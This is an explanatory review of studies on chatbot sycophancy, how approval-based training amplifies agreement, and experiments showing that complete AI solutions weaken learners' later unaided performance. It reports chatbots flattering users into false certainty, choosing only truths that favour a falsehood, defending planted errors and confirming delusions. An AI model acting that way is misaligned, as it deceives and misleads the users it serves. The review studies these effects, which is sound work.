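Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of up to 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy and counted how often the simulated user became at least 99% sure of a false claim. This almost never happened with an impartial chatbot, but it happened in half the conversations with one that was always sycophantic, because the user became certain of whichever opinion they voiced early on. Even when only 10% of replies were sycophantic, it happened measurably more often than with an impartial chatbot.

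Making the chatbot stick to true statements reduced the problem but didn't remove it, because a chatbot can still choose which truths to report. If each piece of evidence has a 40% chance of supporting the falsehood, a chatbot choosing between two pieces has a 64% chance of finding at least one that does (1 − 0.6 × 0.6).

Users also went wrong far less often when they knew that the chatbot might be sycophantic and tried to estimate how much. Moderate sycophancy still raised the risk, but once 60% or more of the replies were sycophantic, these informed users increasingly noticed and stopped believing them. A chatbot that was selective but truthful misled them more often than one that made things up, probably because its bias was harder to detect.

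The remaining risk for an informed user is small. If the user's expectations about the chatbot are correct on average, the rules of probability imply that evidence favouring a falsehood by 99 to 1 can appear in at most about one conversation in 99, whatever strategy the chatbot uses. The dramatic results therefore come from users who assume every reply is impartial. Chandra and colleagues argue that even a slight increase in risk matters when a product has a billion users.

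### Do the model's assumptions hold?

Real users seem to fall between the naive user and the informed one. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people expect some flattery and discount it. In their data, the baseline chatbot brought choices closer together among people who used AI at least weekly than among those who used it less. This is consistent with their suggestion but doesn't prove it. However, Chandra and colleagues describe two men whose chat transcripts show that they came to suspect flattery and kept spiralling anyway.

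The simulated user also has no other source of information. If they read one impartial headline elsewhere for every reply from a chatbot that is sycophantic half the time, the evidence starts to move them towards the falsehood at 80% belief instead of 60%. Friends and newspapers could provide this protection, and someone who withdraws from them would lose it.

The model treats every reply as new evidence. Going from 50% to 99% certainty in a falsehood takes at least 12 more replies in favour of it than against it. A real chatbot may repeat one argument 12 times, which shouldn't persuade an ideal reasoner any more than hearing it once. Repetition may well sway real people, but that would be a reasoning error that the model leaves out.

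The result also depends on the person starting at even odds. Someone who gives an outlandish idea a chance of one in 1,000 would need 29 more replies supporting it than opposing it to become 99% sure, and would at first voice the idea in only one round in 1,000. The model therefore explains how a person drifts to one side of an open question better than how a bizarre belief begins.

### How training on approval increases agreement

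The training that discourages hedging can also encourage agreement, if human raters prefer replies that support the user and the reward model learns that preference. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked out when this happens.

In their idealised account, training multiplies the probability of each possible reply by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward, then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Suppose that a user states a false belief, and that before this training the model agrees with it in a share p of its replies. If every agreeing reply earns g more reward than every correcting one, and β is how strongly training pushes towards high rewards, then

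share agreeing after training = p × e^(βg) ÷ (p × e^(βg) + 1 − p)

With p = 0.3 and βg = 1, agreement with the false belief rises from 30% to 54%. Doubling the strength of training raises it to 76%. If corrections earn the higher reward instead, so that βg = −1, agreement falls to 14%. This kind of training strengthens a tendency the model already has, so a model that starts out agreeing only 1% of the time reaches 2.7% when βg = 1.

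Rewards vary from reply to reply. If training pushes a model only weakly towards higher rewards, agreement increases when agreeing replies earn more on average. Under stronger training, the highest rewards matter most, so a few agreeable replies with exceptional scores can increase agreement even if corrections earn more on average. In computational experiments, Shapira and colleagues found that rewards often favoured agreement and that this changed the models' behaviour in every set-up they considered.

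Cheng and colleagues' participants rated sycophantic replies more highly, and this kind of preference could start the process, but chatbots won't necessarily keep getting more agreeable. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the opening messages from their study to 102 other models from 17 companies. Every model gave more supporting arguments than opposing ones, but they found no upward trend since 2024. Developers may be correcting for the pressure, or users may not want more agreement than they already get. The comparison covered only first replies about economic decisions, so agreement in long personal conversations could have changed differently.

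## Does being given complete solutions weaken people's own performance?

Even accurate help from a chatbot can leave people worse off. Teachers knew about this problem long before chatbots. A student who gets a lot of help finishes more problems but may skip the thinking that would have taught them something, while one who gets too little may stay stuck and learn nothing. *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026) calls this the assistance dilemma, a term from a 2007 paper by Koedinger and Aleven. Teachers try to preserve productive struggle, which is work on a problem that is hard for the learner but still within reach.

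A chatbot that gives the whole answer at once resolves the dilemma in favour of helping. Two sets of randomised experiments have measured how people perform after that help is removed.

### Maths lessons with two versions of GPT-4

*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with nearly 1,000 students at a high school in Turkey. Their earlier working paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, gives the details. In the autumn of 2023, about fifty classes in grades 9 to 11 each had four 90-minute sessions, covering about 15% of the term's maths. In each session, the teacher reviewed a topic, the students worked through practice problems, and then they took an exam without books or laptops. For every exam problem, the teachers had written a very similar practice problem.

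Both the practice and the exam counted towards students' grades, so students had a reason to take the exam seriously, but also to copy answers during the practice.

Only the practice stage differed between classes. Some classes had their textbook and notes. Others had laptops with GPT Base, a chat window much like ChatGPT. Hidden instructions gave GPT-4 the problem and asked it to tutor the student and follow the student's instructions. The rest had GPT Tutor, which used the same window and model, but its instructions also contained the correct solution, the mistakes students were likely to make and how to respond to each. They told the model to ask what the student had done so far, reveal as little as possible at first, and never give the full solution.

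In one problem, students had to find the equation of the line through (−2, 3) parallel to 2x − 3y + 5 = 0. A student who asked GPT Base for the answer would typically get a worked solution, while GPT Tutor had instructions to start by asking what the student knew about the slopes of parallel lines.

| Average score out of 100 | Practice | Exam without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook and notes | 28.4 | 32.1 |
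| GPT Base | 42.1 (48% higher) | 26.7 (17% lower) |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5 (127% higher) | 31.7 (about the same) |

(The scores for the AI groups are estimates that adjust for students' previous grades and other differences.)

The 17% loss is relative to the control group's score and equals 5.4 points out of 100. The estimate is less precise than you might expect from a sample of nearly 1,000, because the researchers assigned whole classes, of which there were only about fifty. Given the margin of error, the loss could be anywhere from about 1 to 10 points, or 3% to 30% of the control group's score. A simpler comparison of raw averages, which the team had planned in advance, put the loss at 3.5 points.

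GPT Tutor's effect on exam scores is also uncertain, ranging from a loss of about 3 points to a gain of about 2. GPT Tutor more than doubled practice scores without any detectable benefit on the exam, which is a poor result if the purpose of practice is to learn.

Distraction from the laptops is unlikely to be the cause. The control classes had none, but the GPT Tutor classes, which had the same laptops, did about as well.

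### Was it the wrong answers?

Unlike GPT Base, GPT Tutor was given the correct solution to each problem and withheld it from students. GPT Base had to solve each problem itself and often failed. When the researchers asked it "What is the answer?" ten times for each of the 57 practice problems, it was right 51% of the time, used a wrong method 42% of the time and made an arithmetic error 8% of the time. Students who used GPT Base might therefore have done badly on the exam because they had learned wrong methods from it.

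Bastani and colleagues tested whether GPT Base's wrong methods had misled students by comparing results across problems. If they had, exam scores should have suffered most on problems matching the practice problems that GPT Base usually got wrong. Its errors clearly lowered practice scores. Its estimated benefit in practice was 45 points smaller on problems where it always used a wrong method than on problems where it was always right. On the matching exam problems, the difference was only 3 points, which could be due to chance.

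Arithmetic errors in the solutions also reduced practice scores about as much as wrong methods did. Students knew arithmetic fairly well, so they should have caught more of these errors if they were following the steps. The researchers conclude that students were mostly copying, and that they did worse on the exam because they had skipped the work.

That is the likelier explanation, but the figures don't exclude the other one. The 3-point difference has a margin that stretches from an 11-point loss to a 5-point gain. On problems that GPT Base always got right, the estimated exam loss was 3.5 points, and that could be chance as well. Combining the estimates with the average error rates gives

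0.42 × 2.9 + 0.08 × 9.9 = 2.0 points

So errors would account for about 2 of the 5.4 points lost, and everything else for about 3.5, though neither part was measured well. Even the 2 points may not come from the errors. Students with GPT Tutor never saw those errors, but they also tended to do worse than the control group on the exam problems whose practice versions GPT-4 got wrong. Such problems probably differ in other ways, such as being harder to learn without a teacher.

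A cleaner test needs an assistant that doesn't make mistakes.

### Fractions and reading with a reliable assistant

Liu and colleagues ran three experiments with 1,222 people in total. In two of them, participants practised on 11 or 12 fraction problems with or without GPT-5, which had the complete solution to every problem, and then attempted three more alone. In the third, participants answered five reading questions of the kind found in the SAT, an American college admission test, with or without GPT-5, and then three alone.

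Participants could skip any problem at no cost, so the results show how often people gave up as well as how often they succeeded.

| Final three problems, without AI | Solved | Skipped | Answered wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 (fractions), had used AI | 57% | 20% | 23% |
| Experiment 1, had worked alone | 74% | 11% | 15% |
| Experiment 2 (fractions), had used AI | 71% | 10% | 19% |
| Experiment 2, had worked alone | 77% | 7% | 16% |
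| Experiment 3 (reading), had used AI | 76% | 8% | 16% |
| Experiment 3, had worked alone | 89% | 1% | 10% |

("Had used AI" means that people had access to it. The last column is the remainder, counting every skipped problem as unsolved.)

People who had been given the AI solved fewer problems in all three experiments. They also skipped more, but the 3-point difference in Experiment 2 could easily be chance (p = 0.24). Uneven exclusions probably inflated the 17-point gap in problems solved in Experiment 1. Experiment 2 fixed that flaw, and even when the researchers kept only people who had solved all three pretest problems, the control group solved more than the AI group (85% versus 78%). In the reading experiment, dropping the two lowest scorers from the AI group narrowed the gap from 13 points to 11.

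Extra skipping accounts for roughly half of each gap, and extra wrong answers account for the rest. Liu and colleagues treat skipping as a measure of persistence, independent of ability, because wrong answers weren't penalized. But someone who can't remember how to divide fractions has less reason to keep trying than someone who can, so skipping probably reflects both persistence and ability.

The results are harder to interpret because one of the three final problems in both fraction experiments, (2/3 + 1/4) × 3/5, had already appeared during practice. People who had worked through it then had a head start over those who had typed in the AI's answer. Doing better on a familiar problem is a real benefit of practice, but a narrower one than being better at fractions.

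The other concerns the instructions. In Experiment 2, the researchers encouraged the control group to use pen and paper and to take their time, but gave the AI group no such advice. Some of the controls will have already been using pen and paper when they reached the final problems. In the reading experiment, too, the researchers encouraged only the controls to take their time. This could explain part of the gaps in Experiments 2 and 3. It can't explain the gap in Experiment 1, where neither group got this advice, but Experiment 1 had the faulty exclusions.

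### People who took answers and people who took hints

At the end of Experiment 2, Liu and colleagues asked the AI group how they had used it.

| Experiment 2 | Share of AI group | Solved at the end | Skipped at the end | Change in share solved since pretest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly took answers | 61% | 65% | 13% | −11 points |
| Took hints or clarifications | 27% | 76% | 5% | +5 points |
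| Said they didn't use the AI | 12% | 89% | 7% | +11 points |
| Control group | – | 77% | 7% | +1 point |

The decline is concentrated among people who took answers from the AI. But they chose to use it that way, and comparing their later scores with their own pretest scores doesn't account for differences in how much people cared.

The Turkish experiment is stronger evidence because the researchers chose which classes got a tool that would give complete solutions. It supports the same conclusion, though the tools also differed in how accurate their help was.

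### The shock of losing the assistant

People in the AI groups lost access to the AI moments before the test. That disruption alone could have lowered their scores for a few minutes, even if their ability had not changed.

In Experiments 2 and 3, the control group lost a sidebar of a few worked solutions or reading tips at the same moment, but that is a much smaller loss than a tool that answers everything. Losing ChatGPT wasn't a complete surprise, because the instructions had mentioned that it would be unavailable for some problems, though not which ones.

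The Turkish classrooms are more informative here. Every session ended with an exam without laptops, so students must have expected it by the second session. Students with GPT Tutor also lost an assistant that had more than doubled their practice scores, yet they did about as well on the exam as students who never had an assistant. If losing help were enough to lower performance, their exam scores should have fallen too.

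Losing access to the chatbot might still hurt people who have got used to complete answers, which GPT Tutor didn't give. An experimenter could separate the two explanations by testing a random half of the participants immediately and the other half the next day, when the disruption should have worn off but the practice would still be missing. Neither team did this. The students in Turkey took their exam in the same session as the practice, and Liu and colleagues say they don't know whether the effect lasts for hours or days.

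### Missed practice

The simplest explanation for the drop is that people who copy solutions don't practise. The Turkish students' messages fit this explanation. In the first session, 38% of the opening messages to GPT Base repeated the text of the question and another 29% asked for the answer. By the fourth session, the most common type of opening message to GPT Tutor proposed an answer (24%).

The same explanation predicts that students in general now know less about whatever they can easily hand to a chatbot. Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026), in *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, looked for this effect in records from ALEKS, an online maths platform with more than four million students a year. They compared word problems, which a student can paste into a chatbot, with problems that require reading and adjusting a graph on the screen.

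Over the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time college students spent learning from word problems fell by 27% relative to graph problems. It fell by 31% in high school and 9% in middle school, with no detectable change among fifth-graders, who probably have the least freedom to use chatbots. The time students spent on the two kinds of problem didn't diverge in supervised placement tests, so it's unlikely that they had simply become quicker at word problems.

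Rismanchian and colleagues also looked at supervised tests of what students remembered, using questions that the platform had assigned at random. The odds of a correct answer to a word problem fell by 25% relative to a graph problem. If students would otherwise have got 70% of the word problems right, they would get about 64%. The estimate uses 6,698 answers, far fewer than the millions used for the study times, and its margin of error ranges from a 2% fall in the odds to a 44% fall.

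The records don't show who used a chatbot, so other changes could have contributed. For example, if students had become weaker readers over these years, they would also have done worse on word problems than on graphs. The researchers point out that the odds of a correct answer to a word problem rose by 85% in unsupervised tests, whereas weaker reading would have lowered them. But students who consult a chatbot during an unsupervised test will score higher regardless of any change in their knowledge. The rise is therefore good evidence that students use AI in such tests, but much weaker evidence about why they did worse under supervision.

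People may also learn less when they look things up with an LLM. *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (2025) reports seven experiments with 10,462 participants. People reported shallower knowledge after reading an LLM's summary than after searching the web, even when the summary came with live links. The proposed reason is that a summary spares readers the work of finding sources and piecing them together.

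Missed practice could also explain the reading comprehension result, though less easily, because five questions are too few to make anyone a much better reader. But the questions were very similar. Each gave two short texts and asked how the author or researchers in the second would respond to the first, or describe its claims. People who worked through five of them could have learned what to look for.

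### Changed expectations and poor self-knowledge

Liu and colleagues suggest two further reasons why people gave up. One is that using AI changes people's sense of how long a task should take. When an AI finishes a problem in seconds, two minutes of working alone may start to feel excessive. They compare this to hedonic adaptation, in which people get used to a pleasant change until it feels normal. The effect could also reinforce itself, because each problem handed to the AI would make the next one seem more tiresome to do unaided.

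The other is that people who never work through a problem alone don't find out what they can do, so they may give up on problems they could have solved.

The experiments tested neither idea. Both would lead people to skip more problems, but so would missed practice. An experiment could separate the effect of expectations from that of missed practice by making the assistant wait a minute before giving a full solution. People who copied the solution would miss the same practice, but they wouldn't come to expect instant results. If expectations cause the extra skipping, these people should skip fewer problems afterwards than people whose assistant answered at once.

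In the Turkish experiment, AI help seems to have made students worse at judging their own ability. Students with GPT Base scored lower on the exam than the control group, but didn't think they had done worse or learned less. Students with GPT Tutor thought they had done better than the control group thought it had, though the two groups scored about the same. This evidence only partly fits the case of people who abandon problems they could solve, because these students overrated themselves, while people who give up that way must be underrating themselves, at least at that moment.

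### Solutions that people learn from

Reading a complete solution doesn't always harm learning. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* reports an experiment with 274 people on maths problems. Those who got help written by ChatGPT improved by 17%, compared with 1.85% for those who got none. Their gains didn't differ significantly from those of people who got help written by human tutors.

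The control groups in the fraction experiments also saw complete solutions, because the correct solution appeared on the screen whenever anyone in either group submitted a wrong answer. People working alone therefore saw a solution after trying the problem, while people with the AI could get one before trying. The harm seems to come from solutions that replace the attempt. This is an inference, because none of these experiments gave everyone the same solution and randomised only whether it came before or after an attempt.

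AI help also doesn't always leave people worse off than having none. *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* cites a programming experiment by Bassner and colleagues (2026) in which students scored higher while practising with AI but showed no significant advantage in what they learned, though the help didn't set them back either. The size of any loss probably depends on how much of the work students hand over and how much they would have learned by doing it.

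### How much help chatbots give by default

Learners can try a problem first only if the assistant waits before helping. In *AI Assistants Overassist*, Teo, Jain and colleagues (2026) built a test called INT-BENCH to measure how readily models step in. A small language model plays a student and writes out its reasoning on a problem, while a stronger model plays the teacher. The teacher model receives the reasoning 50 characters at a time, roughly eight words, and after each piece it either waits or sends a message. It can send only one message per problem.

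The researchers used 1,500 problems from mathematics, code debugging and brain teasers, and four models as teachers, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. The models intervened in 90% of the episodes, on average after seeing 18% of the student's reasoning, although waiting carried no penalty and would have let them see more.

The student would have solved 43% of the problems without help. GPT-5.2 intervened on 98% of those problems, and GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, intervened on all of them. Gemini 3 Flash intervened less often. Across all the models, about 26% of the interventions turned a wrong answer into a right one and 5% did the reverse, so the help raised the student's immediate score.

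In another version of the test, the model acting as teacher read the student's whole attempt and learned whether the final answer was right before deciding whether to intervene. The models then intervened in 54% of the episodes, but in fewer than 3% of those where the student had succeeded. They can evidently leave a successful student alone when they know the outcome. A chatbot in a real conversation doesn't know the outcome, and these models responded to that uncertainty by helping.

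Teo and colleagues also asked 50 people to take the teacher's role on 30 of the brain teasers. Half of the people saw the reasoning piece by piece, as the models had.

| Brain teasers, reasoning shown piece by piece | 25 people | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Intervened | 74% | 94% |
| Average point at which they intervened | 74% of the way through | 24% of the way through |
| Intervened when the student would have succeeded | 37% | 72% |
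| Messages that gave the full solution | 5% | 14% |
| Messages that gave nearly all of it | 30% | 45% |

People waited about three times as long and revealed less. The third row is the least certain, because the student would have solved only six of the 30 puzzles. The human "teachers" were members of the public recruited online, and about two thirds of their messages still revealed the answer, most of the solution or the key idea, compared with 96% of the models' messages. In many of their other messages, people said that a line of thought was wrong or confirmed that the student was on the right track.

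The 25 people who saw the whole attempt still intervened on 40% of the puzzles that the student had solved correctly, while the models never intervened on these. People sometimes praised the student and sometimes pointed out a bad step in a solution that reached the correct answer. Whether the models intervened depended on whether the answer was correct, while people also considered how the student had reached it.

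INT-BENCH measures how models behave and provides little evidence about how their behaviour affects human learners. Its simulated student was a language model given a transcript, which is a poor substitute for a teenager practising algebra. The simulated student did no better on related new problems after getting help, but it also did no better after seeing only the original problem and its own attempt.

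The set-up also differs from ordinary chat, where the user usually asks first, so the figures on how often models interrupt apply best to assistants that watch people work and offer unrequested suggestions. For chatbot users, the figures on how much each message reveals are more relevant, because someone who wants a hint may get most of the solution. Teo and colleagues also told the models to intervene only if truly necessary, and the results were similar. GPT Tutor's instructions were far more detailed. They included a solution and a list of likely mistakes, and they banned giving the full answer.

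## How much depends on the way people use the chatbot?

When a chatbot writes the same code for two programmers, it may deprive only one of them of practice they need. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) distinguishes people who are still forming a skill from people who already have it, and notes that one person can be in both positions. For example, a professional programmer who starts to use an unfamiliar library (a collection of ready-made code) becomes a learner again. Usage logs come mostly from skilled workers and don't show who is learning what, so even many requests for finished code don't reveal whether anyone is missing practice they need.

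The way people use a chatbot might matter, in addition to what they already know. But people choose their habits, so a bad habit may be a sign that someone was already struggling, as with the answer seekers and hint seekers discussed earlier.

### Programmers learning an unfamiliar library

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, ran an experiment with 52 programmers who used Python every week but had never used Trio, a Python library that lets a program do other work while it waits. Participants had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs, one of which had to print each second as it passed while other functions ran. Everyone could search the web. A random half also had a GPT-4o chat assistant that could see their code and would write a complete, correct solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz, without AI, on Trio's concepts, reading code and finding errors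 in it.

The AI group scored 4.15 points lower than the group without AI, out of a possible 27 (p = 0.010). That is about 15% of the available marks, though the paper gives the gap as 17%. The AI group finished slightly sooner on average, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.39). Everyone with AI finished within the time limit, but 4 of the 26 people without it didn't, so the limit may hide part of a real difference in speed.

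The gap appeared both among people with one to three years of coding experience and those with more than seven, which makes sense if they were all new to Trio. It was widest on the questions about finding errors. The typical person without AI ran into three errors while programming and the typical person with AI ran into one, so the control group had more practice at fixing them. Shen and Tamkin think this practice is why the control group learned more, although they didn't test this by varying the number of errors people met.

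The researchers also checked for cheating more thoroughly than is usual in online experiments. In two early pilots, about 35% and 25% of the participants who weren't supposed to use AI used it anyway. The researchers then switched to a recruitment platform that allowed screen recording.

### Six patterns of use

Shen and Tamkin watched the recordings and sorted the AI group into six patterns.

| What people did with the AI | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
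|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over all the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

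The 12 people in the top three rows averaged 33% and the 12 in the bottom three averaged 69%. All 24 averaged 51%, which implies that the control group averaged roughly two thirds. The people in the bottom three rows therefore did about as well as people without AI, but this doesn't necessarily mean that AI harmed only the people who used it passively.

The same figures could arise if AI harmed everyone equally. Suppose that without AI, the stronger half of the programmers would score 82% and the weaker half 50%, for an average of 66%. If AI takes 15 points off everyone's score, the two halves score 67% and 35%. If the stronger half also tend to ask about concepts, they will score about the same as the control group's average, even though they lost 15 points like everyone else.

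Some of the patterns may well be signs of trouble rather than causes of it. People who repeatedly asked the AI to fix their code were the slowest and scored lowest, perhaps because they were already lost. Those who had it write everything may simply have been following instructions, since the researchers asked everyone to finish as quickly as possible and paid a flat $150. Anthropic, where Tamkin works, writes in its summary of the study that the way people used AI "influenced" how much they retained. But the researchers randomised only access to AI, not how people used it, so the experiment justifies that word only for access. Each pattern also rests on only two to seven people.

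Typing out the AI's code by hand may not be much of a substitute for thinking about it, though it is often recommended. In one comparison, the nine people who typed out the code took longer than the nine who pasted it, but did no better on the quiz.

### Asking for the answer, or for enough help to continue

Education researchers named these habits before chatbots existed. In executive help-seeking, learners want someone else to complete the problem or the next step. In instrumental help-seeking, they want just enough help to carry on by themselves. For example, a student who has to prove that n² − 1 is divisible by 8 whenever n is odd might ask for the whole proof, which is executive help-seeking, or for a hint, which is instrumental.

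- **Executive:** "Prove that n² − 1 is divisible by 8 when n is odd."
- **Instrumental:** "I wrote n as 2k + 1 and got 4k² + 4k, which is divisible by 4. What should I look at to get from 4 to 8?"

A good reply to the second prompt would suggest factorising the expression as 4k(k + 1). The student could then notice that either k or k + 1 must be even, which supplies the missing factor of 2.

The wording of a request doesn't always reveal its purpose. Someone who has already struggled with a problem may ask for the full proof to study it. But in *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?*, one student asked a chatbot for a solution and promised to try to make sense of it. The chatbot gave an incorrect formula and invited the student to check it. The student asked it to do the next step instead.

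### Thinking aloud over a board game

*Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (Li, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) compared these ways of asking in two board games. In one study, 139 people finished a game of Connect Four with an assistant available and then finished a similar game alone. In the other, 111 people did the same with Othello, in which players trap and flip each other's discs, but played two games alone afterwards. The researchers screened out skilled players. They gave the assistant, GPT-5.5, the best next move each time and allowed it to reveal the move if asked, so bad advice is unlikely to explain the results.

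A panel of language models labelled every message. "I'm thinking 5, it sets up nicely for future opportunities, diagonally" counted as thinking aloud, while "What should I do now?" counted as asking for the solution. The table shows how the share of each kind of message correlated with a player's final disc count in Othello.

| Share of a player's messages | Game with the assistant | Later games alone |
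|---|---|---|
| Thinking aloud | −0.05 (could be chance) | +0.36 |
| Asking for the solution | +0.38 | −0.22 |

Players who asked for moves tended to do better with the assistant and worse without it. One of them typed "Where?!" and then "now?" four times, and narrowly won after a 68-second conversation. Playing alone later, that player averaged 24 of the 64 discs, against a median of 28.5. Another player explained why they thought White couldn't take a corner, so the assistant could point out something they had missed, that discs also flip along diagonals. That player averaged 36 discs alone, which tied for the best result in the study.

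The correlations are modest. Squaring them suggests that thinking aloud accounts for about 13% of the variation in how players ranked when playing alone, and asking for solutions accounts for about 5%. The two habits also overlap. In Connect Four, people who later played well alone also asked for solutions, but they were more likely to include some of their own reasoning in the request.

Li and colleagues call these results associations because they didn't assign anyone to think aloud. Players who did so may have been people who study a board closely and would have learned from any game. Each player made a first move before the assistant was available. The researchers adjusted for whether that move was right, how confident the player was in it and how skilled the player claimed to be, and the link with thinking aloud barely changed. But these measures hardly predicted later performance even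 among 100 people who played without any AI, so adjusting for them couldn't remove much of the difference in ability or interest.

Users can change the kind of help they get by asking differently. When researchers rewrote real messages as direct requests for the next move and left the rest of the conversation unchanged, the assistant gave more direct answers, as did three other models. The study didn't test whether this changes what users learn. Sharing an idea doesn't guarantee a hint, because the assistant often answered messages such as "I'm thinking c8, is that any good?" with the best move.

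The comparison with the 100 people who had no AI is less alarming than the correlations. Othello players who had used the assistant did about as well alone as people who had never had one. Those who thought aloud in at least 40% of their messages held 1.8 more discs per game than the group without AI, and even the players who asked for solutions most often did not do significantly worse than that group. In this study, some people may have gained from the assistant without others losing. One game may teach a beginner so little that players who relied on the assistant missed hardly any practice. But the 1.8-disc gain may not come from the assistant either, because comparing keen players who thought aloud with everyone in the other group, keen or not, repeats the selection problem.

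### Less confident students used the chatbot more

The proof-learning study followed 153 undergraduates through a mathematics course. A random half got two AI tools after the first midterm exam, and the rest got them after the second. One tool was a chatbot instructed to give hints rather than complete proofs, though students could press it for more. The other commented on a proof only after the student submitted an attempt.

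While only half the students had the tools, those students scored 2.6 points higher on homework than the others. On the next exam, taken without AI, they scored an estimated 2.5 points lower, but the margin of error runs from a 5.6-point loss to a 0.7-point gain. The randomised comparison found no benefit on the exam and can't rule out moderate harm.

Once everyone had access, students chose how much to use each tool. Every 100 messages a student sent to the chatbot were associated with a score about 3 points lower on the following exam. Requests for comments on a submitted proof showed no such link. These estimates adjust for students' previous exam scores and confidence, but not for falling behind after the second midterm, which would probably lead a student both to send more messages and to do worse on the third.

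Less confident students relied on the chatbot more. Among students with the same previous exam score, those one point lower on a seven-point confidence scale sent about 21 more messages. Even if the messages themselves lowered exam scores, at 0.03 points each, the extra 21 would account for only about 0.6 points. Apart from this, exam scores were 4.2 points lower for each point lower in confidence, so chatbot use could explain only a small part of why less confident students did worse.

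*Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* recommends against using an open-ended chatbot as a tutor. This recommendation goes further than the paper's evidence, because students had the chatbot and another tool at the same time and chose between them. The paper acknowledges that its usage results don't establish that the two tools had different effects.

### What overreliance looks like as it happens

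Experimenters usually detect overreliance from the final answer, when it is too late to intervene. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance*, Liu and colleagues (not the team that ran the fraction experiments) looked for earlier signs. They had 77 people use a GPT-4 chatbot, set up to make errors and defend them if challenged, to rank equipment for surviving on the moon or in a desert, summarise a 700-word article and plan a trip to Copenhagen. A browser extension recorded their clicks, scrolling, typing, copying and pasting. Software then grouped similar stretches of activity, each 10 to 60 seconds long, and the researchers compared the stretches typical of people who were misled more with those typical of people who were misled less.

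| Task | People the errors misled more | People the errors misled less |
|---|---|---|
| Trip planning | Copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs | Did so one to three times a minute and sometimes edited the text |
| Ranking equipment | Went back to the chatbot for each item | Read its answer first, then ranked the items themselves |
| Article summary | Scrolled quickly and moved long blocks of text | Made small edits at particular points |

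In the article and trip tasks, some people also spent time reading the task page before they turned to the chatbot. This was never a pattern among those who were misled most.

Nine people did have doubts while ranking equipment. They paused for a long time and then typed a follow-up question, such as "But there is no air on the moon?" They tended to accept the chatbot's defense of its wrong answer, so raising their doubts with it did very little to protect them from the error.

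These signs are not yet reliable enough to warn of overreliance. The software gave every stretch of activity the person's score for the whole task, so the results don't show that people accepted an error at the moment they pasted something. Pasting whole paragraphs also carries more planted errors into the finished text almost automatically, so frequent pasting may partly be another measure of the same outcome. The researchers set the time limits so that people would need the chatbot to finish, and they accept that haste, low motivation or ignorance of the subject could produce the same behaviour. They also say they have too little data to build a model that predicts overreliance.

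### How often people question answers in real conversations

In the real conversations that Biswas and Lin examined, users questioned or disputed an answer in 29% of replies, and these replies tended to be concentrated in certain conversations. In the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five relevant replies, users questioned the chatbot in at least 71% of those replies. These sceptical conversations made up 14% of those about technical help and 12% of those seeking information, but only 5% of those about writing.

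A user who had questioned one answer was about 25 percentage points more likely to question the next than a user who had accepted it. Most of this link disappeared when Biswas and Lin compared replies within the same conversation, so it mainly reflects differences between conversations rather than one challenge leading to another. The logs don't show whether those differences come from the user, the subject or the quality of the answers. Programmers may question a chatbot more than people who use it to write prose, because code that fails to run exposes the chatbot's mistakes and a dull paragraph gives no such signal.

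The task and the stage of the conversation predicted users' reactions better than features of the answer, such as hedges and links, did. Neither predicted them well (0.59 and 0.55, where 0.5 is guessing). A language model labelled the replies. One human reviewer agreed with about nine in ten of those it marked as questioning an answer, but nobody measured how many such replies it missed.

### Asking a chatbot what to think and do

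Some users ask for more than facts or solutions. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Language models rated each conversation for its potential to lead the user to believe something false, make moral judgments that weren't really their own, or act in ways that didn't fit their values.

The potential for false beliefs was severe in 0.076% of conversations, such as those in which the chatbot confirmed a delusion. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 such conversations daily. Moderate or severe potential of any of the three kinds appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle and about 5% of those on health, but in fewer than 1% of those on software.

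Users usually sought the chatbot's guidance rather than having it pushed on them. They asked "am I wrong?" or "what should I say?", the chatbot gave a verdict or a ready-made message, and they rarely pushed back. Some sent its messages to partners or relatives and regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

Sharma and colleagues compare the potential for harm to a doctor's influence over a patient, which is dangerous only if the doctor misuses it. They found signs that users had actually adopted and acted on a false belief in about 0.05% of conversations, and signs of actions that users regretted in about 0.02%. Both figures are probably underestimates, since people who come to regret a message may never return to tell the chatbot, and people who hold a false belief don't usually know it.

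Rates were higher among users who seemed vulnerable, emotionally attached to the chatbot or dependent on it. Such people may be easier to mislead. However, the same model used a single transcript to rate both the user's state and the potential for harm, so a dramatic conversation could have raised both ratings.

People can also hand over a judgment without losing the ability to make it. Sharma and colleagues give the example of people who can no longer navigate by the stars but have GPS, and so have lost a skill without losing control of their lives. Losing the ability to tell what one wants from a relationship would be more serious, but researchers who see one conversation at a time can't tell whether that is happening.

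In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for harm got a thumbs-up more often than average. Users who are pleased with a verdict or a script have little reason to change what they ask for.

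## Do skills people already have decline over weeks and months?

The experiments on complete solutions tested people minutes after they lost access to the chatbot, so they can't show whether an experienced doctor or writer gets worse over months of use. Surveys in which workers report thinking less can't show this either, because they don't test ability.

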